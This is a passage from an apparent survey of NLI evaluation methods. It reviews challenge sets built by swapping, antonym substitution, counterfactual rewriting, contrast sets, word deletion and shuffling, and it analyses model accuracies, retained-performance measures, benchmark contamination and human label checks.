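| Bag of words | 85.6 → 8.0 | 74.0 → 58.0 | 65.9 → 58.9 |
| ESIM | 88.4 → 32.4 | 86.1 → 70.1 | 80.1 → 72.0 |
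| KIM | 89.5 → 9.5 | 84.5 → 79.6 | 78.1 → 67.5 |
| ADV | 85.4 → 86.0 | 75.1 → 64.6 | 70.5 → 50.7 |

KIM is a version of ESIM that also uses WordNet, a database of relations between words. ADV is a model whose training penalised answers that broke logical rules. If the three labels are equally common, ESIM's overall accuracy falls by about 27 points, but 19 of those come from entailments, where a good reader's accuracy would also fall. The overall drop would therefore be a very misleading summary of this test.

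ADV's results on entailments hardly changed when the two sentences were swapped, which Wang and colleagues treat as a reason for suspicion. One possible explanation is word overlap. Swapping two sentences doesn't change which words they share, so a model that equates shared words with entailment would answer "entailment" both times.

The expected pattern doesn't prove that a model understands direction either. After the swap, the bag-of-words model had the lowest accuracy on entailments, 8.0 percent, as a model with the best grasp of direction would, but it was probably using a shortcut. Entailed hypotheses tend to be general, like "There are animals outdoors", and the swap replaces them with detailed sentences that look more like neutral hypotheses.

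The neutral results are hard to interpret because the correct label is uncertain. "I bought 5 books" is neutral given "I bought books", but "I bought books" is entailed by "I bought 5 books". Wang and colleagues assume that such cases are rare, on the grounds that most of the models lost similar amounts of accuracy on neutral items and contradictions. This is weak evidence, since it uses the models' answers to check the labels meant to test them. The labels are most reliable for contradictions, where ESIM lost 16 points and KIM only 5, so knowledge of word relations seems to have helped.

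### Sets with only one gold label

Naik and colleagues included an antonym test among their stress tests. For each sentence in MNLI's validation data, a program identifies the sense of a noun or adjective and replaces the word with an antonym from WordNet. The original sentence becomes the premise and the altered one the hypothesis, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". A sentence paired with itself is trivially an entailment, so the edit in effect changes the label from entailment to contradiction.

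The substitutions produced 1,561 matched and 1,734 mismatched pairs, all labeled contradiction. The six models scored between 6.3 and 36.4 percent on the matched pairs, most of them far below chance, usually because they answered entailment. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 100 percent. A careful human reader would score lower, because some substitutions do not produce a contradiction. In a sample of 100 pairs, at least two of three annotators accepted the label for only 86.

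Low scores are still informative, because a model that scores 6.3 percent on these pairs clearly isn't recognising most of the contradictions. High scores and rankings are harder to interpret, since a model could go from 6 to 36 percent by learning antonyms or by answering "contradiction" more often. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, KIM scored 83 percent on the same test, far above the other models, but KIM gets its antonyms from WordNet, which was also the source for the test.

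In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built a set with more than one label, though most pairs have the same one. They took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word. A synonym or a more general word should give an entailment. An antonym or a different item of the same kind, such as "electric guitar" for "saxophone", should give a contradiction. To avoid nonsensical replacements, such as "Syria" for "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, they discarded hypotheses whose new two-word phrases were rare in Wikipedia. Three crowdworkers then judged each pair, and the majority decided the label.

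The result has 7,164 contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral items. Always answering "contradiction" scores

7,164 / 8,193 = 87.4 percent

which is higher than every system they tested. Glockner and colleagues warn in a footnote that the imbalance makes the set unsuitable as a main evaluation. Their results by category allow a fairer comparison. Of the 14 categories, only the 894 synonym items are mostly entailments. The table separates these from the other 7,299 items and then averages the two accuracies. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

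| Model | All items | Synonyms | Other categories | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 51.9 | 97.5 | 46.3 | 71.9 |
| ESIM | 65.6 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 80.6 |
| KIM | 83.5 | 92.1 | 82.4 | 87.3 |
| WordNet lookup | 85.8 | 70.5 | 87.7 | 79.1 |
| Always "contradiction" | 87.4 | about 0 | about 98 | about 49 |

Weighting the two groups equally moves the constant answer from first place to last and puts KIM ahead of the program that only looks up the two words in WordNet. Glockner and colleagues attribute ESIM's near-perfect score on synonyms to the large overlap between the sentences, which makes a model more likely to predict entailment even if it hasn't learned the synonym.

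A model that always predicts "contradiction" would score the same on every group of contradictions, so constant answers can't explain differences between these groups either. ESIM scored 96.1 percent on colours, 21.0 percent on ordinal numbers and 3.3 percent on planets. It could learn that two words exclude each other, but mainly by seeing that particular pair in training. Its accuracy was 40.2 percent on word pairs that had never appeared in a training contradiction, 70.6 percent on pairs with one to four such examples, and 98.5 percent on pairs with a hundred or more.

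### Rewriting items by hand

People can make many more kinds of edit than a list of word pairs allows. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to rewrite label-balanced samples from SNLI and asked them to avoid unnecessary changes. Some workers rewrote only the premise, once to fit each of the two labels the item did not have. Others rewrote only the hypothesis in the same way, so each original item has four rewritten versions.

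For example, "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". One worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which made the item neutral. A different group of workers checked the new labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9 percent of the data. The test portion has 800 items with a new premise and 800 with a new hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models trained on all of SNLI.

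| Model | Original | New premise | New hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| Hypothesis-only BiLSTM | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |

The 15.4 percent looks alarming but follows almost exactly from the design. A hypothesis-only model gives the same answer to all the items with the same hypothesis. If that answer was right for the original, it is wrong for both rewritten premises. If it was wrong for the original, it must be right for one of the two. With an original accuracy of *A*, the score on new premises is therefore

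(1 − *A*) / 2 = (1 − 0.69) / 2 = 15.5 percent

The same formula applies to any model that never changes its answer when the premise changes. If BERT had never changed its answer, it would have scored 4.8 percent. It scored 54.3 percent, so it usually did change its answer, though the new answer could also be wrong. RoBERTa also usually changed its answer in Srikanth and Rudinger's similar test.

New hypotheses were easier for models than new premises, probably because workers who write a hypothesis to fit a given label leave the same sort of clues as the workers who wrote SNLI. The hypothesis-only model still scored 53.2 percent on the new hypotheses, well above the 34.6 percent for always giving the most common label. Editing premises removes the advantage of such clues, so it is the better way to test whether a model can do without them.

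### Contrast sets and the all-correct score

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts do the rewriting, preferably the people who built the dataset. The experts change a test item in several small ways that usually alter its label, without consulting a model, because otherwise they might drift towards the weaknesses of that one model. The edited versions form a contrast set. Formally, for an item *x*, a contrast set is a sample of pairs (*x*′, *y*′), where *y*′ is the correct label of *x*′ and

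*d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε

Here *d* measures the distance between texts and ε is a small limit. In practice, Gardner and colleagues let the experts decide what counts as a small change. Most edits took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

They also propose a stricter score, which they call contrast consistency. A model gets credit for a set only if it labels the original and all the edited versions correctly:

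all-correct score = sets with every item right / all sets

If a model gets credit for a set only when it labels every example correctly, a model that always gives the same answer gets no credit for any set with at least two different labels. The same is true of a model that ignores the edits.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, but not for SNLI or MNLI. In NLVR2, which is close to NLI, a model decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One edit changes "two" to "three" in a sentence that describes two similarly coloured dogs facing each other. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The scores are in percent.

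| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | All-correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

The all-correct score depends on the size of the sets, so it needs a baseline, as seed-variant accuracy does. NLVR2 has about 2.1 edited items for each original. If errors were independent, the score would be roughly

0.764 × 0.611^2.1 ≈ 27 percent

The actual score is only slightly higher. On BoolQ, with about 4.8 edited items per original, the same calculation gives 17 percent, far below the actual 59. All of that model's errors fall in 41 percent of the sets. Even so, answering a whole set correctly shows only that the model handled the few edits someone thought of, which is why Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets can reveal a failure but not confirm an ability.

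### Automatic versions

Gardner and colleagues doubted that software could make many label-changing edits, because a program that could reliably determine the new label would nearly have solved the task. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, avoid this problem by using only edits whose effect on the label they can state as a rule. Their program parses a sentence with a large hand-written grammar of English, changes one feature of the parse, such as the tense, and generates new sentences from it. The language model GPT-2 then picks the most natural one.

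The rules cover two kinds of label change. Adding "may" to the premise makes an entailment or contradiction neutral, since "Alice may be driving a car" leaves open whether she is. Putting the two sentences in different tenses does the same, because Alice can drive tomorrow and have played the piano yesterday. RoBERTa-large, trained on the original data, had the following accuracies in percent on matched MNLI items:

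| Edit | Correct label | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future premise, past hypothesis | Neutral | 93.2 | 5.4 |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | Neutral | 91.6 | 42.0 |
| "May" in the premise | Neutral | 90.9 | 15.1 |
| Both sentences in the passive | Unchanged | 95.3 | 91.0 |
| "It is Alice who …" in both sentences | Unchanged | 91.9 | 85.2 |

RoBERTa handled rearranged sentences but answered neutral on only 12 of the 221 items with a future premise and a past hypothesis. The unusual grammar of the edited sentences is therefore unlikely to be the main problem.

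Like the antonym set, the label-changing sets have the same correct label for every pair, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 100 percent. The rules also have exceptions. Li and colleagues point out that "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating". Experts agreed with only 76 percent of the new labels in a sample. That is too little disagreement to explain a score of 5.4 percent, but enough to make a score near 100 suspicious. The program could transform only about a fifth of the pairs in each corpus, probably the simpler ones.

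Label-changing edits remain scarce in newer work. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) describes a method that changes the logical form of a question and then translates the result back into English, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. The method yields fewer label-changing edits than label-preserving ones, because a new label often requires substantially different reasoning.

### Changing the numbers in a claim

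More recent language models have been tested on fact-checking, where a model decides whether a claim is true given some evidence. The claim corresponds to a hypothesis and the evidence to a premise, but there are only two labels. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) changed the numbers in real claims so that true claims became false. For instance, if a company's revenue is 5,000,000 dollars in the evidence, it becomes fifty million in the edited claim.

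The table shows accuracy in percent when the models received instructions but no examples. "Raised by 10%" means the new number is a tenth larger than the original and written in words. "Random" means a random number with as many digits as the original.

| Model | True claims, unedited | False claims, unedited | Raised by 10% | Random | Minus sign added | Digits hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
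| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 95.2 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 33.3 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7 | 93.2 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 54.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3 | 93.7 | 68.5 | 91.1 | 62.7 | 10.8 |

GPT-5 is better at recognising false claims than true ones, so it scores 13 points higher on claims with random numbers, which are all false, than on the originals, which are all true. A model that called everything false would go from 0 to 100 percent. Unedited false claims are a better baseline, though an imperfect one, since they can be false for reasons unrelated to a number. Against that baseline, GPT-5 lost 6 points on random numbers and 9 on numbers raised by a tenth, where Llama lost 25.

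An all-correct score would be more informative, because it would require a model to call the original true and the edited version false. The published figures only set limits to it. If GPT-5 was as accurate on the originals of the claims with raised numbers as on true claims in general, it got both versions right for between 63 and 76 percent of them:

76.2 + 86.4 − 100 ≈ 63

The lowest scores come from the edits with the most debatable labels. Aarnes and Setty count a claim as false if its digits have been replaced by "#" signs or if "4%" has become "-4%". They read the reasoning of two of the models and found that the models often treated the "#" signs as placeholders to fill in from the evidence and the minus as a misplaced hyphen, as many people would. A claim with a hidden number is incomplete, so in a three-label task "neutral" might suit it better than "contradiction".

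Adding examples of edited claims to the instructions raised many of the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on rose from 58.8 to 88.2 percent on claims with an added minus sign. But it fell from 71.5 to 63.1 percent on unedited true claims, so part of the gain may have come from answering "false" more often in general.

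## Deleting words, shuffling words and hiding the premise

The edits in the last two sections produce items that a person can still label. Researchers can also remove so much information that a person should no longer be able to label the items, for example by deleting every noun or putting the words in random order. A model that works out what the sentences mean should then lose much of its accuracy, so a small drop, usually a good result, suggests here that the model is relying on something other than meaning.

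Without nouns, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a", and the hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "The are sitting on a". A reader can't tell whether the two describe the same animals, but would probably still choose contradiction if forced to, because "running" and "sitting" remain. Deleting a class of words rarely removes all the evidence for a label, so the main difficulty with these tests is working out what evidence is left.

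Since no label is clearly correct, researchers also have to decide what a good model would do. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, argue that it should pick a label at random, with low confidence. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, also consider a model that answers neutral whenever a sentence makes no sense. On a set with equal numbers of each label, either model would match the original labels a third of the time.

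### Early results on deleted words

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted one part of speech at a time from MNLI's matched validation data, using software to tag the words. BERT, trained on ordinary MNLI data, scored 83.7 percent on the intact items, 74.0 percent without verbs and 69.8 percent without nouns. When the nouns were removed from its training data instead, it scored 80.7 percent on the intact validation items.

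In one item with its nouns removed, the premise is "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis is "Every single is a". BERT correctly labelled this a contradiction, and a person might too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the nouns were. In another, the premise is "The intends that with appropriate in developing this" and the hypothesis is "The discourages to consult with any". BERT again correctly answered contradiction, though a person would have little evidence for that answer.

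The same deletion lowered accuracy more on ANLI (Adversarial NLI), a benchmark designed to contain fewer shortcuts. Its annotators saw a premise and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that a strong model would mislabel. They did this in three rounds, and the model was stronger after the first. On the first round's test items, deleting the nouns lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 73.8 to 43.7 percent, a drop of 30 points, compared with 14 points for BERT on MNLI. Talman and colleagues concluded that ANLI is the better test of inference, although they used a different model on each benchmark.

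A small drop may occur without a shortcut, because the remaining words can be enough to give the answer. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) deleted words from eight of the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language understanding benchmarks that includes MNLI. One task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. RoBERTa's accuracy on this task fell only from 94.6 to 87.3 percent without nouns. One of the reviews still contained the words "unclassifiably awful", which would also be enough for a person to tell that it was negative.

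A model may also infer some of the deleted words. To test this, Talman and colleagues hid one noun in each sentence of a paraphrase dataset and used RoBERTa to predict it. RoBERTa was right 34.1 percent of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7 percent when all the other nouns were missing too. For verbs, the figures were 66.4 and 31.1 percent. RoBERTa could therefore recover some of the deleted information, but not most of the nouns.

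### Early results on word order

Sinha and colleagues made 100 random rearrangements of each MNLI validation item, leaving out items with very short sentences. They shuffled the premise and the hypothesis separately so that no word kept its position. RoBERTa-large labelled 90.6 percent of the original items correctly, and for 98.7 percent of the items it gave the gold label to at least one rearrangement.

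This figure, the paper's best known, is less informative than it looks. A model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts:

1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1

The average over all the rearrangements is more useful. RoBERTa gave the gold label to 70.7 percent of the rearrangements of items it had got right before shuffling, and to 38.3 percent of the rearrangements of items it had got wrong but sometimes got right after shuffling. Its accuracy on shuffled items was therefore about 67 percent, which is 23 points lower than on the original items but twice the level of chance. On the first round of ANLI, a similar calculation gives roughly chance accuracy, yet 89.7 percent of the items had at least one rearrangement that RoBERTa labelled correctly.

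Two experts in natural language inference labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58.1 and 37.8 percent right. Sinha and colleagues had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so comparing the experts with the model isn't fair. The experts' scores do show that the pairs were hard for people but not all impossible, since one expert scored well above chance.

Gupta and colleagues shuffled the words of the hypothesis only and found that RoBERTa kept its original answer for 79 percent of MNLI items. Crowdworkers judged 94 percent of the shuffled sentences meaningless, compared with 8 percent of unedited ones. When Gupta and colleagues instead sorted the words of the hypothesis alphabetically, RoBERTa again kept 79 percent of its answers, with an average confidence of about 95 percent.

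Such models can still learn to detect shuffled word order. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, trained BERT with shuffled examples and a fourth label, "invalid". The trained model gave that label to 99 percent of the MNLI items with a fully shuffled premise and to only 1.4 percent of the intact ones. Ordinary training doesn't teach models to reject shuffled sentences because the data contain none.

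More recent models can also recover a lot from scrambled text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could restore sentences in which the letters of every word had been scrambled, removing 95 percent of the difference from the originals. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models received worked reasoning for hard mathematics problems with its words in random order. They still answered correctly 62 to 90 percent of the time, but less than 3 percent of the time when random words replaced the originals. A strong model that does well on shuffled sentences may therefore be reconstructing them, using only the words it needs, or relying on a shortcut, and the score alone does not show which.

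### Measuring what a model keeps

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the deletion and shuffling experiments with eight large language models and several fine-tuned encoders (models such as BERT and RoBERTa). They first reproduced the earlier MNLI results to within 0.6 points. Their 19 edits delete or keep particular classes of words, shuffle single words or short phrases, hide the premise, or swap the premise and the hypothesis. They ran all 19 tests on only the four open models.

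Their main measure is retained performance, the share of a model's above-chance score that survives an edit:

*R* = 100 × (edited score − chance) / (clean score − chance)

For example, RoBERTa scored 87.8 percent on intact MNLI items and 72.8 percent without nouns. Chance is 33.3 percent, so

*R* = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) ≈ 72

An *R* of 100 means the edit did not lower accuracy, and an *R* of 0 means accuracy fell to chance. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) used a similar measure earlier, called sensitivity, and tested models only on shuffled versions of items they had labelled correctly. The clean score is therefore 100 percent, and sensitivity equals 1 − *R*/100. Sensitivity on RTE was 0.49, so the models kept about half of their above-chance performance.

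The next table gives results with nouns deleted. For most of the language models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first corrected the scores for a tendency to favour one answer. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| System | MNLI, clean accuracy | MNLI, *R* without nouns | ANLI, clean accuracy | ANLI, *R* without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
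| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly all keep between 36 and 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Model size seems to matter little, since the two OLMo 3 models, trained on the same data, keep almost the same share on MNLI.

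The choice of measure affects some of these comparisons. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by similar amounts on MNLI (15 points) and ANLI (about 17 points), but the ANLI drop removed most of its above-chance accuracy, which was only 23 points to begin with. *R* captures this difference, but it becomes unstable when the clean score is low. On the third round of ANLI, RoBERTa scored 45.5 percent, or 12 points above chance, so a change of 1 point in its edited score would move *R* by 8.

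Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, is the exception because it keeps nearly as much on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MNLI, but by their figures Mistral Large 3 keeps only about 1.6 times as much, so Grok differs from the rest in degree. Grok was also tested on just 400 items per task, and the margin of error on its edited MNLI accuracy is about 5 points, or about 13 points of *R*. A result from one model with a margin that wide can't establish that reasoning removes the contrast between the benchmarks.

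These scores all come from one prompt template per task, which is a bigger problem for the scores themselves than for comparisons between edits for the same model.

### Which words matter on each benchmark

The contrast between MNLI and ANLI depends on the edit. These are the values of *R* for OLMo 3 32B:

| Edit | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted | 70 | 19 |
| Verbs deleted | 79 | 49 |
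| Adjectives deleted | 82 | 72 |
| Adverbs deleted | 77 | 83 |
| Numerals deleted | 98 | 71 |
| Determiners deleted | 92 | 91 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 38 | 8 |
| Single words shuffled | 52 | 2 |
| Three-word phrases shuffled | 72 | 20 |
| Premise hidden | 39 | 30 |

Deleting adverbs lowers accuracy more on MNLI than on ANLI, and the other three open models show the same reversal. This is probably because the tagging software counts "not" as an adverb, and negation is one of the best clues to contradiction in MNLI. Numerals matter more on ANLI, perhaps because many of its hypotheses concern dates and quantities in encyclopedia articles.

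Results are less consistent when the premise is hidden. Three of the six language models with comparable scores kept more on ANLI than on MNLI, including GPT-4o, with 37 percent against 26. This is odd if ANLI's hypotheses contain fewer clues. One possible explanation is that language models learned some of the facts in ANLI, whose premises come largely from Wikipedia, in training and can judge a hypothesis as true or false without the premise.

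Scores below chance with the premise hidden also need careful interpretation. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark about Southeast Asian culture, reports that hiding the premise lowered the F1 score of Gemma 3, a language model, from 87.2 to 23.6 percent. The paper concludes that the hypotheses contain no simple clues, because guessing would score 33.3 percent. But a model that answered neutral to everything, a sensible response to a missing premise, would have a macro-F1 of only about 17 percent on a balanced set. Gemma 3's score may therefore mainly reflect a preference for one answer, though it is still good evidence that the model found few usable clues.

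### Has the model memorised the benchmark?

A language model that had memorised MNLI might recognise its items even without the nouns. When public evaluation data is reused, items can easily leak into training data. AfriXNLI, for example, translates part of XNLI, a multilingual NLI benchmark, into 16 African languages. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) found that 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 English pairs occur word for word in XNLI's evaluation data. AfriXNLI's English development set comes entirely from XNLI's, and one model used in that evaluation was, according to its description, trained on data that included XNLI's development set.

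Overlap between a benchmark and a model's pretraining data does not always raise the model's score. *Lost in Inference* measured how much of each SNLI and MNLI validation item overlapped with the pretraining data of two models. Removing the overlapping items left accuracy almost unchanged. Much of the overlap probably came from the premises, which the benchmarks' creators had taken from public texts. A model trained on a premise has not necessarily seen the hypothesis or the label.

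Talman and Chatzikyriakidis reasoned that if memory protects a model against missing words, it should keep more on text that it has seen. They looked for signs of exposure in three ways:

- They hid a content word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. It succeeded on 29 percent of MNLI items and on 27 to 34 percent of ANLI items, once they had excluded words that it could copy from the item's other sentence.
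- They measured how probable OLMo 3 32B found the rarest words in each item, since a model tends to find even rare words predictable in a text it has seen. The first two rounds of ANLI scored highest.
- They searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an earlier version of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found 72 percent of the premises in ANLI's first round, but only 21 percent of MNLI's. Long hypotheses were rare in both cases, with 18 of 448 found for MNLI.

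The text of ANLI was therefore at least as familiar to these models as that of MNLI, yet they kept much less of their performance on ANLI. Whether an individual item's premise appeared in the training data made no clear difference either. In 80 comparisons between items whose premise appeared there and items whose premise did not, 7 differences were statistically significant, some in each direction. Chance alone would produce about 4.

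These checks would miss a paraphrased or reformatted copy of the benchmark, and the search covers only one model family's training data. RoBERTa's results provide a separate argument against memorisation. The model shows the same contrast between MNLI and ANLI, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute its performance when nouns are removed to what it learned from MNLI's training data.

### Do the surviving clues explain it?

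If shortcuts keep scores up, a model should lose fewer points on items that contain them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis split MNLI into easy and hard items with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done, and compared how many points a model lost on each group.

OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items when they deleted the nouns, 10.2 points less when they shuffled the words and 18.1 points less when they hid the premise. The last figure partly follows from the definition of the easy items, which are those that a classifier can label without the premise. A more informative test kept only nouns and verbs, which removes function words such as "no" and "not". In that test, OLMo 3 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.8-27B all lost 2 to 4 points *more* on the easy items.

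The other five models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing, the opposite of what the shortcut explanation predicts. The training data of these models are unknown, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not rule out that the models had memorised MNLI or used clues that a simple classifier cannot detect, such as words shared by both sentences.

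### Testing with new items

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items to exclude memorisation altogether. Most of the premises are sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, with no 13-word sequence in common with the OLMo training data. For 316 items, two language models that were not under test wrote the hypotheses, one for each label. In 168 of these, they followed MNLI's instructions to annotators and saw MNLI examples. In the other 148, they were told to avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair an early version of a Wikipedia sentence with a later one.

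The instructions worked. Of the contradictions written in MNLI's style, 39 percent contain a negation word, and none of the cue-free ones do. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5 percent on the MNLI-style group and 41.9 percent on the cue-free group. It scored only 54.3 percent on MNLI itself, so the imitations somewhat exaggerate the patterns in MNLI.

The table gives *R* for each group.

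| Model | Nouns deleted, MNLI style | Nouns deleted, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
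| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones, but when only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. No model had seen any of these items, so memorization cannot explain either result. Within the MNLI-style group, deleting nouns also lowered accuracy by 11 to 28 points less on easy items than on hard ones, and this time the pattern included GPT-4o and Grok 4.7.

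With about 150 items per group, the difference between two values of *R* has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so DeepSeek's 4-point advantage without nouns could easily be chance. The agreement among eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all labelled the same items. The reversal is more convincing because even the smallest such swing, GPT-4o's, is 22 points. Qwen3.8-27B goes from an advantage of 25 points on the MNLI-style items to a disadvantage of 22.

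The two styles differ in more than their clues. For instance, the cue-free hypotheses are longer, so more words remain after any deletion. This could help explain why models did well on them when only nouns and verbs were kept. But the extra length should also have helped when only the nouns were deleted, and the models did worse in that case.

Function words in MNLI-style items may be more than clues to the label. In "Nobody is in a pool", the word "nobody" also makes the sentence false when a boy is in a pool. Deleting it removes both a shortcut and part of the meaning, so a model that read both sentences properly would also lose accuracy. The reversal shows where the useful information is, but not how a model uses it. The comparison of easy and hard items adds to the case for shortcuts, because it separates items by whether the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the label.

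The models scored between 93 and 98 percent on the intact cue-free items, so they can evidently draw these inferences without the familiar clues. A model that exploits shortcuts on damaged items may therefore not need them on intact ones. However, the items were fairly easy. Fourteen volunteers, none a native English speaker, had labelled them without seeing the intended label, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis discarded every item on which a volunteer disagreed with that label or reported a problem. Most items had only one annotator, so some doubtful labels may remain.

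### When the model already knows the answer

A model can also stay accurate when words are missing by using what it has learned about the subject. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took 1,519 of its yes-or-no questions, treated each question as a hypothesis, and edited only the passages. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5 percent on recent test sets, slightly less than the 64.9 percent for always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers.

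The models tended to answer yes when evidence was missing, which would distort accuracy. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore used the AUC, the probability that a model scores "yes" higher for a random question whose answer is yes than for a random one whose answer is no; chance is 50 percent. Without the passage, five language models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance AUC, compared with 26 to 51 percent on MNLI without the premise. With only the passage's nouns and verbs, they kept 83 to 96 percent, compared with 38 to 47 percent on MNLI.

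Memorising the questions probably doesn't explain the high retention. On related BioASQ questions that ask for a fact, the models retained about as much of their performance without evidence on questions newer than their training data as on older ones. Most likely they knew the biomedical facts. High retention alone might have suggested that they used shortcuts, as on MNLI.

Replacing chance in the formula for *R* with the model's question-only score removes the effect of prior knowledge. *R* then measures how much of the passage's own contribution survives the edit. When only nouns and verbs were left, BioASQ passages kept 51 to 73 percent of their contribution for four of the five models, while MNLI's premises kept at most 25 percent. For the fifth model, GPT-4o, the BioASQ figure was 23 percent, with an interval from −14 to 50. GPT-4o answered so well without the passages that they added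 only 5 points to its score, too little to measure the loss from an edit.

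## Human checks on the labels of challenge sets

An edited item usually gets its gold label from a rule, such as "replacing a word with its antonym produces a contradiction". These rules have exceptions. Naik and colleagues mention the sentence "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", in which "yes" is filler, so replacing it with "no" does not produce a contradiction. A model that labels such a pair correctly is marked wrong. To find out how often a rule fails, researchers ask people to label some or all of the edited items.

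### How to run a check

A typical check covers about 100 randomly chosen items, which gives only a rough estimate. If 86 of 100 labels are right, the Wilson interval for the whole set runs from about 78 to 91 percent. Even if all 100 are right, the true rate could be as low as 96 percent. Estimating a rate of 86 percent to within 3 points takes about

1.96² × 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.03² ≈ 510 items

Annotators should work blind, choosing among the three labels without seeing the intended one. Someone who sees the intended label only has to find a reading that fits it. The annotators who labeled Naik and colleagues' items with added tautologies worked blind, as did the volunteers who checked Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new items in 2026. In MERGE, by contrast, Zgreabăn and colleagues checked the variants themselves, saw which word each replacement had displaced, and assumed that the seed item's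 label was correct. This check measures errors introduced by the edit but misses any that the variant inherited from its seed.

Using several annotators protects against one person's carelessness, but it also changes what the result means. If three annotators each choose the right label 86 percent of the time, independently of one another, at least two of them will choose it for 95 percent of the items. A rate based on majorities therefore looks better than one based on individual answers. Two annotators can also agree by luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

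κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two of MERGE's authors independently rated 300 SNLI variants. Their agreement was high, with kappas between 0.77 and 0.89 depending on the type of word replaced, but both had helped design the edits.

Researchers should also collect separate ratings for the label and the wording, because an absurd sentence can still have the right label. In one early MERGE variant, a worker on a cherry picker in a palm tree became "a hole". Zgreabăn and colleagues gave the variant 1 out of 5 for fluency and 5 out of 5 for preserving the inference. A variant passed if its two scores totaled at least 9.

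### Published rates

The table compares checks on Naik and colleagues' tests, the MERGE variants, Verma and colleagues' paraphrases, and Li and colleagues' tense changes and additions of "may".

| Set | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Items where at least two of three annotators accepted the label | 86% |
| Numerical reasoning | The same | 91% |
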